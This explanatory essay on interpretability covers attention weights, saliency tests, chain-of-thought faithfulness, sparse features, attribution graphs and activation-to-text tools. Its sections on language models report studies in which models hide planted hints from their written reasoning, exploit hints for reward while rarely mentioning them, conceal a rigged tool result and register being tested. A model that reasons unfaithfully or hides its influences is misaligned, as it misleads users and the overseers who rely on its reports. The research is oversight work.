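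Even a good set of highlights needs checking against the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tests whether its classifier makes the same prediction from the highest-scoring words alone.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues built a model that gives each prediction along with a rationale, a short extract from the text that keeps neighbouring words together. One part of the model chooses the extract and another classifies the text from the extract alone, so the user can see everything the second part received. But the extract doesn't show why the first part, which read the whole text, chose it. As with prototypes, the developer has to design the model to provide this cue.

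### Does attention explain?

Many text models use attention, which looks like a ready-made explanation. The model has an internal state, a list of numbers, for each word position and gives each position a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its output on the weighted average of the states. Since the weights are part of the calculation, researchers often highlighted the words with high attention weights and treated them as the reason for the prediction.

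In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention explains a model's predictions in classification, question answering and inference between sentences. If it does, they argued, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. Neither was consistently true. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball. In one negative review, the model's attention was high on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", but Jain and Wallace could move it to other words, including "was", and get essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the attention weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

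One possible reason is that most of their models read a text in both directions, so the state at each position also holds information about the neighbouring words. Attention to "was" may then reflect information about "waste". When they used a simpler model, in which each state held only its own word, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, separately for each text, and left the rest of the model alone. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights gives the same number. A fair alternative would be a complete model that had learnt different attention for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may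 be one explanation among several, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

They proposed four tests:

- They replaced the learnt weights with equal ones. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so such datasets can't settle the question. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For some diabetes notes it varied a great deal, which makes the swapped weights less striking.
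- They trained complete rival models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention differed less than in the original experiment.
- They gave each set of weights to a simple model that sees every word in isolation. On film reviews, the original weights led to an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights to 0.863 and the rival's weights to 0.700.

The last result suggests that trained attention captures something about which words matter, but it doesn't show that the weights reveal how a model reached a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the successful rival weights are a concern for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation.

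Later work has mostly narrowed the claim for attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for words should use attention rather than methods designed to produce them. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, collected the replies to the two papers and found that the answer varies with the task. Attention seems informative about grammar, for instance in linking verbs to their objects, but in classifying a single text it works more like a gate than a measure of importance. In one study they cite, removing the words with the highest attention changed the decision less often than removing words chosen using gradients.

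Transformers, the design behind current language models, add a further difficulty because they stack many layers of attention. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, though developers still widely use them for debugging. Suppose the position of "bad" puts 80% of its first-layer attention on "not" and 20% on itself, and the last layer attends only to that position. Displaying only the last layer's weights would highlight "bad" alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a correction called attention rollout, which averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, to account for what each position keeps of itself, and then multiplies the results across layers. In the example, rollout attributes 40% of what the last layer takes from that position to "not". Relevance propagation instead passes the class score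 backwards through every component, keeping the total the same at each layer.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the most defensible use of attention is as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening, for example by switching off an attention head (one of the parallel sets of weights in a layer). Earlier researchers did this for all 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest average weights were not always the most important. Intervention can also miss heads that matter, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little.

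Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, instead increased the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in four small language models that predict the next word. Two models showed no effect, one showed early signs of harm, and in the fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, and they confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances. Still, attention weights are hard to treat as a measure of importance if such a large change makes so little difference.

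### Time series

A single heart monitor reading, like a single pixel, means little, so the usual cue for a time series is a highlighted interval and, where there are several signals, the signal it belongs to. Occlusion also works on time series, but the result depends on what replaces the covered values. Replacing two seconds of a heart trace with zeros produces a flat line, which a model may treat as an alarming sign. *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor* (2021) applies occlusion to one-dimensional data about turbulent flow. It measures the change in the model's error instead of its output, to show which stretches of the input affect accuracy. This requires knowing the right answers, and because the measure ignores the sign of the change, it doesn't show whether covering a stretch made the prediction worse or better. In video,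 a fixed mask soon misses a moving object, so *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) adapts its masks across space and time.

### Cue forms by data and model

| Data | Model | Usual cue | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Linear score, rules or GAM | The formula, rules or curves | How does the model treat cases in general? |
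| Table | Any opaque model | Attribution or counterfactual | What set this case apart, or what would have changed the output? |
| Image | Any classifier | Occlusion map | Which regions lower the score when covered? |
| Image | Neural network with accessible gradients | Gradient map | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? |
| Image | Convolutional network with accessible internals | Grad-CAM map | Which regions count in favour of this class? |
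| Image | Part-prototype model | Matching parts from training images | Which learnt parts did the model find? |
| Image | Neural network with accessible internals | Test of a named concept | Is the class score sensitive to, say, stripes? |
| Text | Any classifier | Highlighted words or phrases | Which words change the output when removed? |
| Text | Model that extracts a passage and then classifies it | The passage | Which part of the text did the final stage receive? |
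| Text | Model with attention | Attention weights | Which positions did the model combine, as a hypothesis to test? |
| Time series | Any model | Highlighted intervals in each signal | When, and in which signal, did the output depend on the data? |

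## Cues for large language models

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 300-word reply is therefore a chain of several hundred outputs. The methods for text classifiers still work on any one of them, since a researcher can delete a word from the question and see whether the next token changes. But someone who asks whether to refinance a loan wants to know why the model advised her to wait, not why it chose a particular token, and it could have worded the same advice in thousands of other ways.

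Users can also ask a language model to explain its output, which they cannot do with the loan formula. The model will give fluent reasons for anything it has written, addressing the exact point the user raised. But these reasons are also output from the model. Training favours text that resembles what people write and that raters approve of, and it normally does not check the reasons against the computation that produced the first answer.

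Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file and writes a decision with reasons. The file includes a note from a branch employee: "I'd turn this one down." The model writes a refusal letter that cites the applicant's debt and late payment. If the bank deletes the note, runs the model again and gets an approval, the note decided the case, but the letter didn't mention it. The applicant could not discover this from her letter, because both reasons are sensible and both facts are in the file.

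### What the model writes about itself

Reasons given after an answer cannot have caused it, so they are useful only as a report, and the report can be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Researchers there traced the internal activity that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer when it added 36 and 59. Part of it worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and part of it did addition. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the 1. That description would help a child learning arithmetic, but it is not an accurate account of what the model did.

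Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, is more promising. The model takes this reasoning as input when it writes the answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Developers now train reasoning models to write such text at length before they reply. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents this as a change to the black-box problem, but does not guarantee that the text is a perfect record of how the model reached its answer.

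A model's written reasoning may not have influenced its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may write out every step correctly, then copy 32 as its answer without mentioning where the number came from.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test this by adding something irrelevant to the prompt, checking whether it changes the answer, and reading the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the addition. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their written explanations, the models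 defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. They also used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in settings where exploiting a hint earned the reward. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

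Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. He took 498 four-option questions and randomly picked a wrong option for each. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to that wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced the answer if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

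| Hint in the prompt | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

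The sixth hint, which put the wrong option first, influenced too few answers for comparison. For the other hints, the reasoning mentioned influences that break a rule more often than those that resemble social pressure. Young cites a study that found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The branch employee's note is closest to the professor's opinion, so a model's reasoning may often omit influences like it.

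The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size hardly predicted the rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. He also scored the same answers in another way, first searching for words such as "professor" and then passing the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because a text can mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's own deduction. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of 12 by the first method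 and first by the second. A claim that a model's reasoning is "75% faithful" therefore means little unless it comes with the hints and the scoring rule.

Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what came before. Either way, a developer who reads the reasoning has a cue that a customer who receives only the answer lacks. If the bank's model mentioned the branch note in its reasoning, and the bank sent the applicant only the last paragraph, the refusal would be partly interpretable to the bank but not to her.

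### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability that people can trust. In the revised paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give four conditions for a faithful one:

- Each step must be causally relevant. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step did no work.
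- The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning covers up.
- The text must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause. It need not report every internal calculation.
- The steps must be sound by the usual standards of logic, law or whatever field applies.

The last condition is doubtful. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strict, because a model can reason badly, but then count all four conditions as jointly necessary. If interpretability means giving users cues, an accurate report of bad reasoning is one of the most useful cues a user could get, just as it was useful to learn that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

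Barez and colleagues sort the known failures into three groups and say how much a reader can still learn in each. Reasoning that rationalises a planted hint is actively misleading, because it describes a process that didn't decide the answer. In silent error correction, a model might write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 and then add the correct length, 13, without comment. The answer is right but the written reasoning contains an error, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. The sum 36 + 59 is an example of a hidden shortcut, where the text may be coherent but leave out part of the computation. Nobody can detect these shortcuts without looking inside the model, but Barez and colleagues call such text incomplete rather than false, and useful if somebody validates it.

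They mainly object to how people use written reasoning. They collected 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and had a language model classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety case depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The first version of the paper reported about 25% overall, based on the simpler question of whether a paper treated the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. The figures are rough because there were few medical papers and a language model did the classifying, but the practice is clearly common.

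Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A few sentences can't include everything in a computation spread over millions of numbers. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts left out the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the same texts. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. In another, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether its direct answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the texts they could test contained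 a step that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, the chance was almost 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the others. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in data tags or visual marks. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the professor case was incompleteness.

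The figure of 0.9 could arise even if any single response rarely mentioned the professor. If every attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. A developer can sample 16 responses and read them all, but a user normally gets one. Their last experiment found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect to the answer, so the text can influence the answer. But text that argues for the hinted answer while hiding the hint would have the same effect, and this is what worries Barez and colleagues.

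The two sides disagree more about what readers should be told than about the evidence. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring, provided that people test it and report the tests. A cue may leave out some details but not others. A letter about the loan formula could omit the exact weights and still be a good cue, but it could not omit the late payment if that was why she lost out to her neighbour. By the same standard, reasoning that omits a hint that reversed the answer fails the user who asked why, even if every step contributed to the answer.

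One way to avoid the dispute is to compute the answer from the written steps. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model translates a question into a computer program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For the triangle, the program would add three numbers, and anyone could check that it returned 30. The reader can see how the program produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method also doesn't help with questions that nobody can turn into a program, such as whether an applicant seems trustworthy.

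Written reasoning is still a useful cue in late 2026, especially on hard problems where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. But the best models now need those steps less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2025, one could argue that a problem was too hard for a model to solve without written reasoning, so the model must have relied on it. That argument may no longer hold for the same problem. This is a large part of why researchers want cues from inside the model.

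### From neurons to features

Inside a language model, each token position has an activation at every layer, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers first hoped that each number, or neuron, would correspond to a single concept, but mostly found that they did not. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Pairs could represent many more concepts than single neurons, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs.

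A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here each d is an entry in the dictionary, called a sparse feature, and each a is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training forces almost all the strengths to be zero for any given activation. These features are patterns inside the model, unlike income or debt, which are inputs to it. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and names it.

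Feature names have turned out to be less exact than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. A label is only a cue to what a feature represents, so a user who trusts it may misunderstand an output even if the feature did affect it.

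Some researchers now think the original hope was partly right. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function, often with a few related ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that reactions ranged from enthusiasm among people outside the field to mild approval among specialists. The blogger thinks the work is important but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what most neurons do is different from knowing how thousands of them combined to produce one reply.

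### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model's features combine to produce its output. Researchers list the features that are active on one prompt, estimate how strongly each one raises or lowers the others and the next token, and discard the weak links. The resulting diagram runs from the words of the prompt, through intermediate features, to the output.

In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favour "Austin". There was also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong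 evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because the swap should not have changed the answer if the model had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin.

If a user asked the same model how it arrived at Austin, it would probably write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. That explanation would be correct here, but the model would also give it if it had memorised the pair, just as it described carrying the 1 when it had done something else. The user can distinguish the two cases from the graph but not from the explanation alone.

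However, a graph covers only one prompt, and someone has to name and group its features before users can understand it. A reply of several hundred tokens would need one graph per token.

### Turning activity into text

A newer kind of tool produces sentences instead of diagrams. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, which makes it impossible to check a description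 directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss 20 to 40 percent of the variation.

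This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructions depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

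One of their cases combines all the cues described so far. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a simple sum, whose answer is 491, with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 without mentioning the tool's result, so its answer was right but gave a wrong impression of where it came from. The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had computed 491 while processing the question and used that result when writing the answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active from the question onwards, and in the final step it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

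The same behaviour would be harmful if the tool were the bank's database. Suppose the applicant has paid her debt down to 10, but the assistant reports the 15 from her original letter as though it had just looked up the figure. Her score would be −0.3 instead of 0.2, and only someone who compared the two numbers would see any sign in the transcript of what went wrong.

The descriptions in the 491 case also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore infer that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This interpretation is reasonable but unproven, and a reader who saw only the word "deception" might conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

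Editing a description is a stronger test. The researchers had the model complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and found that the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between them. When the shift was strong enough, the lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

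The main weakness is confabulation. The descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, and there is no comparable way to check a description that attributes a suspicion or an intention to the model.

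Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check such claims indirectly, by examining whether the model represented its situation as a test even when its written output did not mention one. The descriptions mentioned tests more often during actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These results show that the measure moves in the right direction across many transcripts, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular one.

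### Who can use these cues

Almost all the people who use sparse features, graphs and activation descriptions are researchers. The tools require the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model never get, and interpreting the results takes a lot of training. Under this definition, a model can be fairly interpretable to a few dozen people at the company that made it and a black box to everybody else. Researchers have released code and trained tools for some open models, so outsiders can inspect those, but only if they know what to look for.

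Other users can benefit without seeing the cues. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or Arabic to questions in English. A user could have asked the model why, but would have received only a guess. The descriptions showed that, on very slight evidence, the model had represented the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it switched. This led the researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The users needed working software more than an explanation, and the cue helped the people who could repair it. That isn't enough for a person contesting a decision, who wants her own case explained, because nobody at the company that made the model will trace it for her.

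Both large research groups have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Smith and seven co-authors in December 2025, described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular problems. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had wanted to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact, but doing this fully has proved difficult. Translating models' activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on such tools. They help to investigate why a model misbehaved and to notice problems that its written output leaves out. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

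This fits the idea of a cue better than the older goal did. An investigator can tolerate many false details in a description if they use it as a lead and confirm it with a graph, an edit or the training data before acting on it.

### Explanations in conversation

In 2025 Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps a person understand it through conversation. The model gradually infers what the person knows and adapts its explanations, as a teacher would, and the person comes to understand the model better in turn. Kim and colleagues contrast this with methods that inspect a model from outside. They also hope it could teach people concepts that a model uses and humans don't yet have.

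The case for conversational explanations comes partly from research on learning. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) point out that people are more likely to learn from explanations that fit what they already know. A letter explaining a loan refusal can't do this, because the bank writes it before it knows what the applicant has misunderstood. Suppose she can talk to an assistant that runs the loan formula whenever it needs a figure. If she still believes that the bank rejects anyone who has ever paid late, the assistant can show her a late payer who would get the loan. If she plans to sell her van to reduce her debt, it can ask whether she needs the van for work, which the bank's data doesn't record. If she does, it can warn her that the lost income would lead to another refusal.

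Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty also cite evidence that producing an explanation can teach people more than receiving one. The assistant could ask her what she thinks would happen if she earned 46, and correct her only if she is wrong. This takes more effort than reading a summary, and people tend to prefer simple explanations that take little effort, even though they don't necessarily learn from them.

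That preference is a risk as well as an inconvenience, because a model that adapts to a person can adapt to what she wants to hear. If the applicant asks, "It's because of my neighbourhood, isn't it?", the true answer is that the formula doesn't include her address. But in Young's experiment, the professor's opinion was one of the two hints that most often changed the answers, and a user's own firm opinion puts similar pressure on a model. Training the assistant on customer ratings would probably make this worse, since agreement is pleasant. A long conversation can also make a false account more convincing, because the model can answer each doubt as it comes up.

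The danger depends on what made the decision. If a loan formula made it, the bank can record every figure the formula returned and compare it with the assistant's explanation. If a language model made the decision itself, every reply about it is another self-description, with the same problems as a model's account of how it added 36 and 59. Kim and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their approach gives up completeness for interaction and suits cooperative models better than high-stakes settings where a model might deceive.

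They also expect conversational explanations to be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the procedure. Two applicants with identical files may ask different questions and leave with different accounts of the same refusal, both perhaps accurate. An auditor can review a standard letter once, but she would have to read a sample of conversations, and to judge whether the assistant corrected what each applicant believed, she would need to know what they believed at the start.

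## Checking that a cue is true to the model

An auditor who reads the bank's letters can judge whether they are clear, but not whether they are true. Suppose the bank uses a neural network, and its letters give a short employment history as the reason for refusals, even though the network did not use employment history. A refused applicant spends a year in one job, applies again and is refused again. Without an explanation, she would have known that she didn't know the reason, but the false cue made her confident in a wrong one.

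Leue and colleagues require "provably correct" information in their definition of an explanation. Anyone with a calculator can prove that a cue about the loan formula is correct, but for large networks researchers have mostly had to rely on indirect tests, each of which can pass a false cue or fail a true one.

### Why experts' approval is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that checking a cue against an expert's judgment, for instance by comparing a heatmap with the area a radiologist would mark, measures only whether the cue is plausible. People cannot judge whether a cue reflects a model's computation, because if they understood the computation they wouldn't need the cue. The expert's marks also show what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. A heatmap that always marked the lungs would have satisfied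 every radiologist and hidden the models' reliance on the side markers. An expert may also reject a true cue because the model uses a real pattern that no expert knows about, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured both properties on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In one task, a model reads an article about a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. The table compares four ways of ranking the words by importance. Agreement with the marked evidence runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the average drop in the model's probability for its answer after the highest-ranked words are removed.

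| Ranking | Agreement with people | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Attention picked out much the same passages as people did, but deleting them affected the model no more than deleting random words. The model was poor at this task (F1 score 0.429), so it may have had little reasoning to explain. The pattern was similar but weaker on film reviews, where the F1 score was 0.970. Attention matched people's choices more closely than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but deleting the words LIME chose lowered the probability more (0.187 against 0.129).

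Better decisions by users don't prove that a cue is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

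### Randomising the weights

A cue that describes what a model has learnt should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrawing the heatmaps at each stage. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backprop, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

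The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. The outline of a bird is a convincing heatmap for "bird" whatever the network does. A bank could make the same mistake in a letter that says "your late payment is unusual among our applicants", because that sentence would stay the same even if the model gave late payments a weight of 0.

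In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. The networks learnt over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. Changes in a map are hard to judge by eye. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, still showed the shape of a bird after several layers had been randomised. But the signs of its values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, no longer matched the original map.

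Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond to the digit too, so a true cue would look similar for the trained and untrained networks. They built tasks in which the right answer was known and the cue for an untrained network should look different. One used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. Plain gradients did the same, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

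Passing the test is weak evidence that a cue is true to the model, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows. A method that produced random specks would get one of the best possible scores, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. This may partly explain why gradient maps, which are rather speckled, do well. A true cue should also keep some of its features, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, and the lake should stay blank in both maps. The choice of randomisation technique also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

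Researchers still treat passing the randomisation test as enough to show that a cue is true to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong, because the specks would also pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the more defensible claim that an unchanged cue is probably generic. Even then, Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example suggests trying a second task before discarding the method.

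### Removing what the cue marks

A more direct test removes the part of the input that a cue marks as important, and then tries that part alone. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures. If x is the input, r the marked part, and p the model's probability for its original output, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

The classifier gave the photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a cat, which fell to 0.40 without the top left patch. If the patch alone gives 0.75, the comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A good cue has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a value of 0 means that the marked part is fully sufficient.

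A cue could get a perfect sufficiency score by marking the whole input, so the tester has to control how much the cue marks. DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. For comparison, they also scored a random ranking, which reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058 on the film reviews, so attention's 0.129 is less impressive than it looks.

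The main weakness of these measures is that they run the model on inputs unlike its training data. When a grey square covers a cat's face, the probability may fall because the picture is odd rather than because the face mattered. One remedy, called remove and retrain, is to delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this as one of its checks. The new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, but it is a different model. If the first model relied on ears and the second learns to use whiskers instead, the accuracy may hardly fall even though the cue correctly marked the ears.

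Nauta and Seifert also mention findings that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. For example, cutting out exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. They also warn about duplicates, like the four tyres of the car in the earlier example, and recommend removing every patch that resembles the marked one. Redundant evidence causes the same problem in tables. If an applicant's income and debt are enough for a refusal by themselves, a test that measures only the decision would show no effect from her late payments.

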